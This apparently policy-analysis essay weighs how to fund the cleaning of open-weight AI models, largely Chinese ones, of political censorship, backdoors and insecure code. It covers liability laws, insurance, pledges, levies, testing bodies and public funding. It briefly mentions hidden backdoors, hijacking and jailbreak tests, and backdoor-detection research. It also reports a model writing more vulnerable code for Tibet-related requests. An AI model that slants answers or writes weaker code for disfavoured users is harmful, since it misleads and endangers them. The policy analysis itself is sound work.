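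The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, has written two model bills for American states that treat hosts in opposite ways. The *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026) explicitly covers open weights. A developer that releases them would be strictly liable for five years for reasonably foreseeable catastrophes involving the model or anything derived from it. Hosts, deployers and modifiers that are not frontier developers would be exempt.

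The proposal would do little to pay for cleaning open-weight models. It defines a catastrophe as at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, $1 billion of property damage or significant disruption of critical infrastructure. The suggested threshold for a frontier developer is a training run of more than 10²⁶ operations, about 30 times what DeepSeek used for R1's base model. Even if a Chinese developer crossed that threshold, an American company hosting its model would have no new reason to clean it.

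The Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* (2026) comes closer to making the right party pay. It would treat advanced models as products and make developers, hosts, deployers and companies that retrain models for resale jointly liable for harm from a defect, if their own acts or omissions helped to cause it. A host that ignored a known security weakness could therefore owe a victim the full amount. Someone who substantially altered the model would replace the developer as manufacturer only for harm that the alteration caused. Ordinary retraining wouldn't count as substantial alteration, nor would changes that the developer should have known the release would make possible. If a model was released with permission to modify it, the developer would usually remain responsible for its original faults, although a Chinese developer might never pay.

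### What insurance could add

A host with $1 million in assets has little reason to spend $3 million to avoid $6 million in damages, because it can go bankrupt and leave most of the damages unpaid. Compulsory insurance could correct this. An insurer that expected to pay $6 million for an uncleaned model would have to charge at least that much, but could charge far less for a cleaned one. The host would then save money by cleaning the model.

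Cyber insurance provides a precedent. *Operational Agency* (2026) describes how insurers moved from broad, expensive policies to specialised ones that require particular security controls, and suggests that AI insurers could audit models and refuse to cover unsafe designs. An insurer might also reduce the free riding. If one insurer covered hosts serving all 500 deployers, it would face $15 million in claims, so it could profitably pay for the cleaning itself and give the cleaned copy to all its clients.

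Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, favours a similar arrangement for the largest AI developers, though not for open weights. The law would require these developers to insure against catastrophes and would be designed to encourage a single specialist insurer, ideally one owned by the companies it covers. Trout works for a company that insures AI but says the company did not fund the research.

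Trout's analysis gives less support to insurance against ordinary faults. Insurance can make companies less careful because someone else pays for their mistakes, so it reduces harm only if the insurer's checks outweigh this effect. Trout finds less room for improvement with small risks and accidents that affect a product's own users, because customers already punish bad products. This is less convincing for cleaned models because many customers don't know which model is inside a product or whether it is faulty. But an insurer may not know either. It can check whether a model refuses questions or obeys malicious emails, but it can't price the risk of a backdoor that no scanner can find. Trout also notes that insurers have sometimes charged too little to win customers, or encouraged box-ticking.

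### Safe harbours

A safe harbour protects a company from some liability if the company meets set conditions. California came close to adopting one for AI. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) describes a version under which courts would have presumed that a developer had taken reasonable care if an approved private body had certified its model. The injured person could have presented evidence to the contrary.

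The version that became law on 9 September 2026 is much weaker. Under the text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), an audit that follows the state's standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a case about harm from AI. Audits are voluntary, and the state has until 2028 to set the rules for recognising expert auditors. The provision about court cases covers the "modification" of a model, so a company that cleans an open-weight model could use an audit in its defence, although the law was not written for open weights. The law bars recognised auditors from accepting fees that depend on the result, which is sensible because buyers can't check the work themselves.

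Other proposals reward disclosure more than performance. Illinois's SB 3444 would shield the largest developers from liability for critical harms they did not cause intentionally or recklessly, if they published a safety protocol and a transparency report (Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026)). Munis (2026) reported in April that OpenAI backed the bill and Anthropic backed an opposing one. The RISE Act, a bill in Congress, would give legal protection to developers that publish documents about their models and the instructions they give them, according to VentureBeat. Neither protection would give a host much reason to repair a model that someone else made.

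The value of a safe harbour for cleaning depends on the testing standards behind it. Suppose a host could escape all $6 million of liability by passing a test that only counted refusals. Retraining the model to pass might cost $290,000, and the host would have no legal reason to spend the other $2.7 million on checking facts, languages and security. Limiting the safe harbour to the faults that the test measures would avoid this. A host that passed a hijacking test would have some protection if someone hijacked the model, but none if the model wrote insecure code.

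### Can liability reach censorship and hidden faults?

Political slant rarely causes an injury that a court will compensate. The AI LEAD Act would help slightly, because its definition of harm includes financial and reputational injury. A bank that lost money on Chinese property after a model omitted the risks might have a claim, but a student who learned a false history of Tiananmen would not. Extending liability to false history would also raise serious free-speech problems in the United States, and according to its findings, the bill is meant to work "without implicating expressive speech".

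Liability for insecure code might indirectly reduce censorship. Hirundo's results suggest, but don't prove, that removing a model's political bias also makes the code it writes more secure. If so, a host worried about insecure code might remove the bias too, though it could still choose a repair that affects only the code.

It can also be hard to prove what caused an injury from insecure code. In CrowdStrike's test, R1 wrote vulnerable code 19% of the time for an unnamed customer and 27.2% of the time for an industrial control system in Tibet. If the difference is real, political bias caused only about 30% of the vulnerable programs written for Tibet ((27.2 − 19)/27.2 ≈ 0.30). American civil courts normally require plaintiffs to show that the alleged cause is more likely than not, so every Tibetan victim who blamed the bias could lose, even though the bias had harmed about 30% of them.

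Courts can sometimes find fault without knowing what happened inside a model. Anat Lior, a law professor quoted by Axios, points out that if a driverless car runs a red light, a court can infer fault from that alone. The AI LEAD Act would let courts infer a defect from the kind of accident. A victim could then argue that the model wrote dangerous code without having to explain why it did. But that would also make the host liable for ordinary mistakes, which removing political bias would not prevent. The host might do better to test the code or stop offering the model for programming.

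Alternatively, the host could pay every victim 30% of their loss. The total would match the harm that the bias caused, so the host would have the right incentive to remove it. Some American courts already award damages in proportion to probability when a doctor's mistake reduces a patient's chance of recovery. Extending this to software would require reliable probability estimates for each model, which few people besides its developer and host could produce.

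Victims also have to find the company responsible. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) notes that open-weight models often pass through many stages of modification and redistribution, frequently across borders. Host liability makes the search easier, because a victim only has to trace the harm to the company that ran the model. Host liability doesn't help when firms like Airbnb run their own copies, so deployer liability would still be necessary.

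### Would hosts leave?

A host with 50 deployers would face $1.5 million in damages under strict liability, so it would not spend $3 million on cleaning the model. If it earned less than $1.5 million from the model, it would stop offering it. Its customers might move to a larger host that could afford the cleaning. They might also download the original model and run it themselves, and then no one would stand to lose enough to justify cleaning it.

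The Institute for Law & AI argues that strict liability makes developers pay only for the harm they cause, so an AI system that does more good than harm should still be profitable. This is less likely to hold for hosts of open-weight models, because competition passes most of the benefit on to their customers. If a model brings customers $5 million in benefits and causes $1.5 million in harm, it is worth hosting, but a host that earns only $500,000 from it will stop offering it if it has to pay for the harm.

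Negligence might work better for small hosts. A court that compared costs would find the host with 200 deployers careless for not spending $3 million to prevent $6 million of harm, but would excuse the host with 50 until a clean copy was available. But the small host's victims before then would get no compensation. Courts would also have to estimate what cleaning costs and how well it works, which even specialists find difficult.

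### Protecting people who clean in good faith

Liability would give volunteers the most reason to stop publishing cleaned models. Suppose a university laboratory publishes one that prevents 90% of the harm to all 500 deployers and their customers. The laboratory has prevented $13.5 million of harm and earned nothing, so if it had to pay for the remaining $1.5 million, it would be better off not publishing the model. The AI LEAD Act has no exemption for free software. It would also make some contractual limits on a developer's liability unenforceable, so an "as is" licence might not protect a volunteer whom a court treated as a developer.

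Liability rules for cleaned models could follow a 1996 American law that protects people who donate apparently wholesome food to charities in good faith, unless they are grossly negligent or intend harm. Similar protection could encourage volunteers to publish cleaned models, but it would also protect some careless volunteers. Someone can sincerely want to remove censorship and still check none of the new answers for accuracy, which might well fall short of gross negligence.

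A better rule would separate the faults a cleaner leaves behind from those it adds. The cleaner would never be liable merely because an original fault survived. For new faults, it would be protected only if it had published what it changed, how many of the new answers it had checked, and the results of the same tests run before and after cleaning. Those tests would have to cover hijacking and harmful requests. The cleaner would lose the protection if it made a false claim about the model.

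The test on harmful requests matters because removing political refusals resembles removing safeguards. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, lists product liability for deployers of modified models as one response to people who strip out safeguards. Protecting anyone who called their work "uncensoring" would weaken that response. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) warns that a developer's size is a poor guide to risk, so limiting the protection to small projects would not solve the problem either.

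Protecting a careless volunteer would do less harm if the hosts and deployers using the model remained liable. A host that faced $6 million in damages would have good reason to test a free copy before switching to it, and to reject one whose author had checked nothing. The host should not be able to avoid liability by cleaning the model itself and claiming the volunteer's protection. Otherwise it could retrain a model cheaply, publish the file and keep selling access with less legal risk than before.

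## Could the firms that benefit pay together?

The companies that benefit from cleaning could agree to share its cost. In the invented example, cleaning costs $3 million, so each of the 500 deployers could pay $6,000, gain $10,000 and end up $4,000 better off. But a deployer that let the others pay would be $10,000 better off, so each has a reason not to pay. A conditional pledge, a membership body or a compulsory levy could reduce this free riding, though each has weaknesses.

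### A pledge that binds only if others sign

People may refuse to fund a public good for two reasons. *The private provision of public goods via dominant assurance contracts* (Tabarrok, 1998) gives the example of a town that needs a dike to stop a flood. Residents may stay at home because they expect their neighbours to do the same, which would make any effort a waste, or because they expect the neighbours to finish the dike without them.

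An assurance contract is a pledge that takes effect only if enough people join. If each deployer promised $6,000 on condition that all 500 signed, no company could waste its money or free ride. But the pledge could fail just because companies expected it to, as with the all-or-nothing payments described earlier.

Tabarrok's solution is for the organiser to pay everyone who signed if the project fails. Suppose the payment is $100 each. A company that refuses to sign gains nothing. A company that signs gains $4,000 if the other 499 deployers also sign and $100 if any of them refuses, so signing is better either way. Cato Unbound's *Making Markets Work Better* (2017) cites a laboratory experiment by Cason and Zubrickas in which such contracts increased the supply of public goods.

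Real deployers are less predictable. If each is 99% likely to sign, the chance that all 500 sign is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7%, so the organiser will nearly always owe about $50,000 in bonuses. Asking for only 400 signatures at $7,500 each makes success more likely, but then every company can hope to be one of the 100 that pay nothing.

The organiser also has to guess what cleaning is worth to each company. Suppose the values range evenly from nothing to $20,000, and each company knows only its own. By Tabarrok's formula, the most the organiser can expect to collect, after paying any bonuses, is

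*V* × *K* × Pr(exactly *K* companies sign) = $10,000 × 250 × 0.0357 ≈ $89,000,

where *K* is the number of signatures required and *V* is the lowest value at which a company will sign. This is about 3% of the cost of cleaning. The sum is small because the organiser can only charge for the chance that a company's own signature decides the outcome, and among 500 companies that chance is slight. *Scaling laws for dominant assurance contracts* likewise argues that these contracts raise little money when it is hard to identify many people who value the good highly.

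A pledge is more realistic for a few large hosts. If ten hosts with 50 deployers each had to pay $300,000, and each host was 99% likely to sign, the chance that all ten would sign would be about 90%.

### A membership body

Free riding is much easier to prevent if only those who pay can use the result. Tabarrok shows that signing the contract is then everyone's best choice, however many signatures it requires. A membership body could charge 400 deployers $7,500 each, clean and test the model, and share the file and test results only with them.

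But a file that 400 companies hold is unlikely to stay secret. Test results would leak even faster, since outsiders could infer that a model had failed when members stopped using it. Secrecy would also deny the benefit to the other 100 deployers and their customers, just as a host's private copy would.

The case for keeping some test questions secret is stronger, because developers can train a model to pass questions they have seen. For this reason, Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, wants a future standards body to write tests that AI companies can't see (*A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*). A membership body could publish its results, keep some questions private, and sell members services that outsiders can't copy, such as tests of their own modified models. Those fees might pay for the testing, but members would have no special reason to pay for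 a cleaned file that everyone could download.

### A levy on hosts

A government could instead make everyone pay. If all 500 deployers rented the model from hosts, a levy on hosts of $6,000 per deployer would raise the $3 million. A host with 200 customers would pay $1.2 million, and a host with 50 would pay $300,000. A levy could also fund work that the deployers would reject as a group, such as a $6 million cleaning job that mostly benefits outsiders.

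Deployers could avoid a levy on hosts by downloading the model. If 150 did so, the other 350 would each pay about $8,600. If another 100 left, the remaining 250 would each pay $12,000, more than cleaning is worth to them, so they would have reason to leave too. Those who left could still use the cleaned file for free.

A broader levy would be harder to avoid. *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) proposes charging companies that sell computing power, who would pass the cost on to all their customers. The proposal would spend the money on safety testing of advanced models, but the same levy could fund cleaning. It would reach a company that runs Qwen on rented chips, but not one that owns its chips. The rate could also be very low, since cleaning ten models a year at $3 million each would take 0.03% of $100 billion in computing sales.

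The disadvantage is that companies would pay even if they never used a faulty model. Someone would also have to decide which models and faults to spend the money on, and because that body's income would be guaranteed, it could spend badly for years.

### What technology companies have paid for

Technology companies have shared the cost of repairing free software before, usually after a scare. In 2014 researchers disclosed Heartbleed, a flaw in the encryption software OpenSSL that let attackers read private data from web servers' memory. Much of the web depended on OpenSSL, which had been receiving about $2,000 a year in donations. Within weeks the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that supports open-source software, set up the Core Infrastructure Initiative. About a dozen companies, including Google, Microsoft and Facebook, each pledged at least $100,000 a year for three years. The money paid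 for two full-time OpenSSL developers and an audit of the code.

Other important software stayed neglected. In December 2021 a flaw in Log4j, a record-keeping tool maintained by volunteers, exposed a vast number of systems to attack. Two months later Microsoft and Google put $5 million into Alpha-Omega, a project that finds and fixes flaws in widely used open-source software.

In March 2026 the Linux Foundation (2026) announced another $12.5 million for Alpha-Omega and the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), which had taken over from the Core Infrastructure Initiative. The money came from Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, GitHub, Google, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI. Only five corporate groups therefore paid for work that benefits almost every company that uses software, since Microsoft owns GitHub, and Google and Google DeepMind share a parent company. The same sum would pay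 for four $3 million cleaning jobs.

These groups have produced useful but modest results. daily.dev's *Tech leaders invest $12.5M in open source security* reports that in 2025 OpenSSF completed more than 60 security audits and fixed 52 vulnerabilities. By comparison, AWS notes that one AI model, Claude Opus 4.6, had found more than 500 serious flaws in open-source code by early 2026. Finding flaws has become easier, so the shortage is now of people to fix them. Google's *Our latest investment in open source security for the AI era* lists deploying fixes as one purpose of the new money.

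### Why cleaning is harder to fund than a patch

A software patch may change only a few lines, which other programmers can read and check. Once the project's maintainers accept it, later versions normally include it. Retraining can change nearly all of a model's weights, and nobody can check the result by reading it. Alibaba and DeepSeek are unlikely to build an American company's political corrections into their next releases, so funders would have to pay again for each new model.

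Companies readily agree that software shouldn't leak passwords, but they may not agree on whether a model's answer about Taiwan is slanted, and some have business in China to protect. Among Alpha-Omega's funders, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google sell models that compete with Qwen and Kimi, so they would be paying to make rivals' products more attractive. Amazon and Microsoft, which also fund it, have more to gain because they rent out other companies' models.

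Many firms want to keep using Chinese models. Just Security's *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models* reports that 179 AI companies signed a letter in 2026 urging the US government not to restrict Chinese open-weight models, and that OpenAI, Google, SpaceX and Amazon joined later. But signing a letter costs nothing, so the signatures are weak evidence that these firms would pay to clean the models.

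### Europe's security attestations

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act gives manufacturers a reason to pay for checks on open-source software. It requires them to check the security of the components in their digital products, including those that volunteers wrote, and most of its duties apply from December 2027. Article 25 (reproduced in Cyberday's *Article 25*) allows the European Commission to set up voluntary attestation programmes. Under these, developers, users or third parties could assess whether open-source software meets some or all of the Act's security requirements, and manufacturers could rely on the result.

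Suppose 500 manufacturers would each spend $5,000 checking the same component. A shared attestation that cost $100,000 would replace $2.5 million of work, at $200 each. Giacomoni (2026) argues in *ORC's Joint Statement* that such programmes could bring open-source projects long-term funding. But if the attestation is public, manufacturers can free ride on it just as they do on the software. Neag warns in *Preserving Open Source Sustainability While Advancing Cybersecurity Compliance* that some forms of self-attestation could undermine the purpose of Article 25.

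The programmes are at an early stage, and slides at the open-source conference FOSDEM in 2026 listed attestations as the subject of a study. As with the Product Liability Directive, it is unclear whether bare weights count as open-source software. Even if they do, an attestation would cover security but not political slant. It would fund repairs only indirectly, when someone had to fix a model before it could pass.

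### How a standard creates paying customers

Deployers won't pay extra for a cleaned model if they can't tell it from a renamed one. If a trusted test can distinguish them, buyers can require a pass in their contracts, which makes passing worth money. In the example, a host with 200 deployers loses $1 million by cleaning a model. If cleaning also qualified the host for a contract worth $1.5 million in profit, the host would come out $500,000 ahead.

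The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposed such a plan in the August 2026 Just Security article *Test, Standardize, Restrict*. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) would work with American developers on tests for jailbreaks, hijacking, backdoors and ideological alignment with a foreign adversary. NIST can't make its standards binding, so cloud providers and large corporate buyers would adopt them first, to satisfy customers and auditors. Federal purchasing rules would follow. NIST's guidance on protecting sensitive government information, SP 800-171, took a similar path and is now a contractual requirement for defence contractors.

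The article proposes testing models, not cleaning them, and concludes that no Chinese model would currently come close to passing. But the standard would apply to any model, so a cleaned copy could pass where the original failed. The standard would not fund cleaning, but it would give hosts a reason to pay for it.

Cloud companies may be unlikely to go first, because a company that adopted a strict standard alone would have to withdraw cheap models that its competitors kept selling. The federal government doesn't face this problem, because it can set conditions for its own contracts. However, officials have also suggested banning Chinese models from government systems. If the ban covered cleaned copies, federal purchasing would reward cloud companies for dropping Chinese models and give them no reason to clean any.

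### Tests as a condition of sale

*Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* proposes that every highly capable model, American or Chinese, be required to pass tests for cybersecurity, biological weapons and loss of human control before entering the US market. Tech Policy Press' *How the US and China Can Step Back From the Battle* suggests enforcing such a rule through the companies that distribute models, such as cloud providers, GitHub and Hugging Face. They could host a foreign open model only after it had passed.

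A host that wanted to sell Kimi K3 would then have to fix whatever the model had failed on, which is a strong reason to pay for repairs. But the proposed tests don't cover political censorship or slanted answers, so the model could pass even if the host removed neither.

Hassabis and Thomas both want the tests run by an industry-funded body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA is a private organisation that writes and enforces rules for American brokerage firms, supervised by a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Under Hassabis's plan, developers of the most capable models would at first volunteer them for review up to 30 days before release. Later, these models would have to pass before they could be sold in the United States. Less capable models would be exempt.

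Thomas deals more directly with open weights. Foreign developers who give models away have little reason to pay for American tests, so the companies deploying them would bear the cost. To avoid repeated testing, the government could test open-weight models at public expense and keep a register of those it approved. If a model failed, a company could submit a proposed repair and pay for the retest. Companies could deploy only registered models and would face penalties for falsely declaring that they had not weakened a model's safeguards.

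| Proposal | Cost to small firms | Main risk of capture | What the money buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary standard, then federal purchasing | Avoidable, unless their customers require a pass | American developers help to write the tests | Testing, though contracts could reward cleaning |
| Tests as a condition of sale | High for a small host if it must pay for the test | Depends on who runs the tests | Inspection |
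| Hassabis's industry body | None for less capable models | Large developers provide most of the money | Inspection |
| Thomas's industry body and register | Lower if the model is already on the register | Large developers vote on the rules | Inspection, with repairs at the submitter's expense |

None of this is in force. The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls* reports that officials had circulated a draft order for a self-regulatory body. In September 2026, six large American companies instead made voluntary commitments on independent audits and internal controls (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). They have until 31 December to hire the auditors (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). The commitments concern how these companies control AI development,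 so they don't obviously cover a Chinese model that one of them hosts.

### Small firms and large ones

A test costs a host about the same however many deployers it serves. If the test costs $200,000, a host with 200 deployers pays $1,000 per deployer, while a host with 50 pays $4,000.

Exempting small models would help, but it would also exempt many of the models that people clean. Thomas's proposal would initially cover developers of models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, far more than R1's base model needed. Widely used Qwen models with around 30 billion weights would probably also fall below that threshold. Exempting small hosts would leave their customers with untested models. A public register avoids this trade-off, because a small host can use a model that someone else has already tested.

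Large companies could capture an industry body in two opposite ways. Hosts would want easy tests that let them keep selling cheap Chinese models. Developers of closed American models would gain from tests too hard for a free rival, or a volunteer's cleaned copy of it, to pass. Thomas would give foreign developers no vote, so Alibaba's American competitors would help set the rules for its Qwen models.

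Thomas would limit capture by giving independent members a two- or three-seat majority on the board. FINRA has a similar safeguard but wants to abandon it. Bureaucracy Times' *FINRA Seeks to Reverse Public-Majority Governance Rules* (2026) reports that in November FINRA asked the SEC to let industry members outnumber public ones by one or two seats. The public majority dates to a 1996 enforcement case in which the SEC found that traders had unduly influenced FINRA's predecessor. FINRA argues that the main conflict ended when that predecessor sold the Nasdaq stock market. Even so, an AI body could start with an independent majority and lose it later.

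Industry funding can create a conflict of interest even when the board is independent. In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy compare industry-funded testing to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when bond issuers paid the agencies that rated their bonds. They would use only non-industry money to write standards, let AI companies fund shared testing equipment, and have public-interest institutions do the testing. This would suit cleaning well, because whoever defines a "slanted" answer should not profit from the definition. But it would still pay only for testing models, not for cleaning them.

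### Paying for the repair

Thomas's register comes closest to funding cleaning. But if a host spends $3 million repairing a model and the government adds the repaired copy to the register, every other host can use it for free, so each host would wait for another to submit the repair.

Under American pesticide law, a company that relies on safety data a competitor submitted within the past 15 years must generally offer to compensate that competitor. An AI register could likewise charge companies for using a repaired model and pass the money to whoever repaired it. The weights would stay public, so researchers could still examine them, but deploying them without paying would be illegal.

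In the example, a host with 200 deployers would spend $3 million and gain $2 million from its own customers. If the other 300 deployers each paid $6,000 to use the repaired copy, the host would receive another $1.8 million and end up $800,000 ahead. It would need 167 of them to pay to break even.

The register would have to audit repair costs to stop hosts from inflating them, and it might never find companies that ran the model privately. It would also need a test for each fault it paid hosts to fix. If it tested only for the dangers that Thomas and Hassabis emphasise, a host that removed political slant would not be reimbursed for that work.

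## Should taxpayers pay, and for cleaning or for replacement?

A levy or register works only if someone can find the companies that use a model. General taxation doesn't depend on finding them, and it can pay for work that mostly benefits outsiders. Taxpayers could fund research on hidden faults, regular published tests, cleaned copies of existing models, or new models whose training anyone can inspect.

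| What the money buys | Likely cost | Who benefits | How often to repeat it | What remains unproved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research on detecting backdoors | Perhaps $10 million a year | Users of all models, open or closed | Continuously, as attackers adapt | Whether the methods work on the largest models |
| Regular published tests | $60 million a year in one proposal | Buyers, hosts and cleaners | For every important release | Whether buyers act on the results |
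| Cleaned copies | About $0.3 million to $3 million per model | Users of that model who install the copy | For every release worth cleaning | Whether enough users switch, and whether a backdoor remains |
| New models with known origins | About $260 million a year for computing alone in one plan | Anyone who wants an open model, including firms that refuse Chinese ones | For every generation | Whether they can match Chinese models on price and quality |

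The lower cleaning figure is the earlier estimate for basic retraining, and the upper one comes from the invented example of 500 deployers. The research figure is also illustrative and assumes five teams at $2 million a year each.

### Research and testing

The total budget for TrojAI, the US intelligence programme on backdoors, does not appear to be public. The Army Research Office, which ran the original call for proposals with the intelligence agency IARPA, planned a two-year effort with several teams. The final report came out in February 2026, about six years after the programme began. Reese and colleagues say that the programme's benchmark datasets have become a standard in AI safety research, and that the problem is hard enough to need more work.

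Private firms have little reason to create such datasets, because every rival can use them. Government money is also less likely to be wasted here than on cleaning a particular model, since a detection method can stay useful longer than the model it was tested on. But a grant does not guarantee a result, and six years of work did not produce a reliable way to certify a large language model.

Testing is closer to a service a government can order and receive. For the 2026 fiscal year, Congress gave CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, up to $10 million, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). A bill by Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032. Obernolte called that amount "insufficient" and offered an amendment for $100 million, but withdrew it because nobody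 yet knew what CAISI needed. The House Science Committee voted 29 to 0 to send the bill to the full House. If it becomes law, it would only permit the spending, and Congress would still have to provide the money each year.

Just Security argues that $60 million a year would pay for a robust testing operation, including regular evaluations of Chinese models, but it does not break the figure down. If 500 companies would each otherwise spend $120,000 a year testing the models they use, public tests that replaced this work would save them $60 million in total. The real saving would be smaller because companies would still have to test their own products.

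A legal deadline for publishing test results might achieve as much as a larger budget, at almost no cost, because more money would not fix every delay. The Just Security article's author, who worked on AI diplomacy at the State Department, saw CAISI test DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release. The results went unpublished for months because the Commerce Department's leaders could not decide what to do with them. By contrast, CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute published their joint assessment of Kimi K3 a week after its launch.

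Public tests would also show which models need cleaning and whether the cleaning worked. But CAISI's recent assessments of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 did not measure censorship, so a bigger budget for CAISI would help with censorship only if Congress or the Commerce Department asked CAISI to test for it.

### Paying for cleaned copies

Thoroughly cleaning ten models a year at $3 million each would cost $30 million, half of the proposed testing budget. Whether this is good value depends on how many deployers install the clean copies. In the invented example, each deployer that switches creates $30,000 in benefits but spends $12,000 on installation and testing, a net gain of $18,000. At least 167 of the 500 deployers must switch to justify spending $3 million on a model. If the government publishes a clean copy and only 50 deployers install it, the public loses $2.1 million, even if the cleaning worked.

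Cleaned models also go out of date quickly. DeepSeek replaced the original R1 within 14 weeks of the first cleaned version of that model. A government that took a year to award a contract would often finish cleaning a model after most users had stopped using it. A public programme would need a standing team or contracts agreed in advance, with each model chosen only when it is released.

#### Would the government pay for work that companies would do anyway?

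Perplexity cleaned R1 in four weeks without public money. If a government had offered $290,000 for the same job, Perplexity would probably have accepted, and taxpayers would have paid for work that would have been done anyway, which economists call crowding out.

In Bergstrom, Blume and Varian's model of public goods, if a government funds a good by taxing the people who already contribute to it, and takes no more from any of them than they were giving, they cut their contributions by the amount of the tax and the total stays the same. If it taxes people who contribute nothing, the total rises, although contributors still cut back somewhat. General taxation falls almost entirely on people who have never paid to clean a model, so by this reasoning it should increase the amount of cleaning.

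Evidence from charities suggests that the reduction can still be large. The economists James Andreoni and Abigail Payne found that government grants to American charities displaced about 75 cents of private donations per dollar, mostly because charities that received grants did less fundraising. That figure does not apply to companies that clean models for publicity, because they differ too much from charity donors. Public funding might still displace private money in a similar way, because a firm with a reliable public contract has less need to find paying customers.

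A government can limit crowding out by paying only for work that companies have neglected, such as outside testing, fact-checking new answers and cleaning later releases.

#### Auctions, prizes and promises to buy

A government could also avoid paying the full cost. In the example, a host with 200 deployers needs only another $1 million to break even, and a host with 350 needs nothing. The government doesn't know these figures, and hosts would exaggerate their need if asked, but it could hold an auction in which companies bid the smallest subsidy they would accept to clean a model and publish the weights. A host that expected rivals to copy the weights and undercut it would ask for more than $1 million, though it should rarely need the whole $3 million.

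A prize pays only for success. In 2025 the US defence research agency DARPA awarded $8.5 million to three winning teams in the final of its AI Cyber Challenge, a contest to build systems that find and repair software flaws. *Open Models, Closed Minds* (Stout, 2026) notes that DARPA released the contestants' systems as open source, so any defender could use them.

A prize for cleaning would need a similar condition, along with test questions that contestants could not see beforehand. But five teams might each spend $1 million on the same model when only one good copy is needed, and small laboratories might be unable to afford the work before winning. Prizes suit research on detection better. Organisers can plant backdoors in test models, keep the triggers secret, and pay the teams that find most of them. They can't offer a prize for removing an unknown backdoor from Qwen, because they couldn't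 tell who had won.

A purchase commitment is a promise to buy something that does not exist yet. In 2009 five governments and the Gates Foundation launched a $1.5 billion commitment to buy pneumococcal vaccine for poorer countries. Manufacturers received a higher price for the first doses in return for charging less later. An agency could similarly promise to rent a certain amount of computing from any host offering a cleaned copy of a named model, provided the copy passed a public test and its weights were free to download. This would guarantee the copy at least one customer. But the agency would need a real use for the model, and it would have to name the model before the next release made it obsolete.

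### The case for building something else

Some companies refuse Chinese models because outsiders cannot see the training data, and cleaning a model such as Qwen does not resolve that objection. Cleaning also depends on Chinese companies continuing to publish good models. The House Homeland Security Committee and its partner committee on China cite reports that Beijing has considered restricting overseas access to its most advanced models. If China stopped releasing weights, the models available for cleaning would soon be out of date.

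The committees' November 2026 report recommends building an American alternative. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) lists some of its 12 recommendations, including an American open-weight initiative, systematic evaluation of Chinese models, and an "AI bill of materials" that would identify the models inside a product. The committees would also bar models developed in China from federal contract work and sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. Cleaning a model does not change where it was developed, so a ban worded this way would presumably cover cleaned copies.

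To support the initiative, the chairmen asked the administration to give American developers of open-weight models access to federal computing resources and to have agencies use the developers' products, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models*. Access to the computers would reduce the cost of building the models, and agency use would supply customers. Both are subsidies even without a new budget line, because computers used to train a chatbot are not available for other work.

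#### What Congress and the administration have begun

The more modest Open-Source AI Leadership Act passed a House subcommittee on 1 September 2026 (Office of Rep. Gabe Evans, *Rep. Gabe Evans’ Open-Source AI Leadership Act Passes Energy & Commerce Subcommittee*, 2026). The bill would direct the Commerce Department to identify barriers to adopting American open models and work with companies to remove them. The department would also assess leading models from "foreign adversary" countries for risks including censorship and inaccuracy, and publish a comparison with American models.

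Evans's office mentions no money for building or cleaning models. The public assessments could still be valuable because they would regularly cover censorship. It is less clear whether the bill would help American companies that clean Chinese models. It supports open models that "U.S. persons" develop and excludes those developed by covered countries or entities they control. Nous Research is American, but its cleaned model Arete started as Alibaba's Qwen, so the Commerce Department would have to decide who developed it.

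The administration has also shown interest in open models. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September that developing more of them was key to competing with China (Revell, *Bessent says US needs more open-source AI models to compete with China*, 2026). In August, the Energy Department started the Genesis Open Models Initiative with companies, national laboratories and universities to produce open-weight models for scientific research (DeepTech深科技, *美国AI4S战略进入实施阶段，能源部牵头打造“创世纪”开放科学大模型*, 2026).

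This initiative belongs to a much larger programme, the Genesis Mission, which is worth $5 billion according to *DoE Fires The $5 Billion Starter Gun For Its AI-Targeted Genesis Mission* (Burt, 2026). Companies including Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have added tools and computing credits worth $2.4 billion (Wilkinson, 2026, *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission*). These sums show that the US government can assemble resources on the necessary scale, but they are meant for science, and a model that helps to design battery materials would not necessarily replace the one that answers Airbnb's guests.

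#### What an open model costs

The AI researcher Nathan Lambert launched the ATOM Project (American Truly Open Models) in August 2025. The campaign calls for at least one American laboratory with 10,000 or more leading chips to focus on open models. Renting 10,000 chips all year, at the $3 an hour per chip assumed earlier, would cost about $260 million, plus staff and data. Owning the chips might be cheaper but would require a large upfront payment.

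Two existing projects are much smaller. Both are fully open, meaning they publish their training data and code as well as the weights. Ai2, a nonprofit research institute, makes the OLMo models. In 2025 the US National Science Foundation and Nvidia awarded an Ai2-led project $152 million in money and equipment over five years to build open models for science. Two Swiss federal universities and the national supercomputing centre built Apertus. The board that oversees the universities gave the wider Swiss AI programme 20 million francs for 2025 to 2028, in addition to time on a public supercomputer.

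The formula used earlier to cost cleaning gives a rough price for the final training run of each model.

| Model | Weights | Training text | Estimated cost of computing |
|---|---|---|---|
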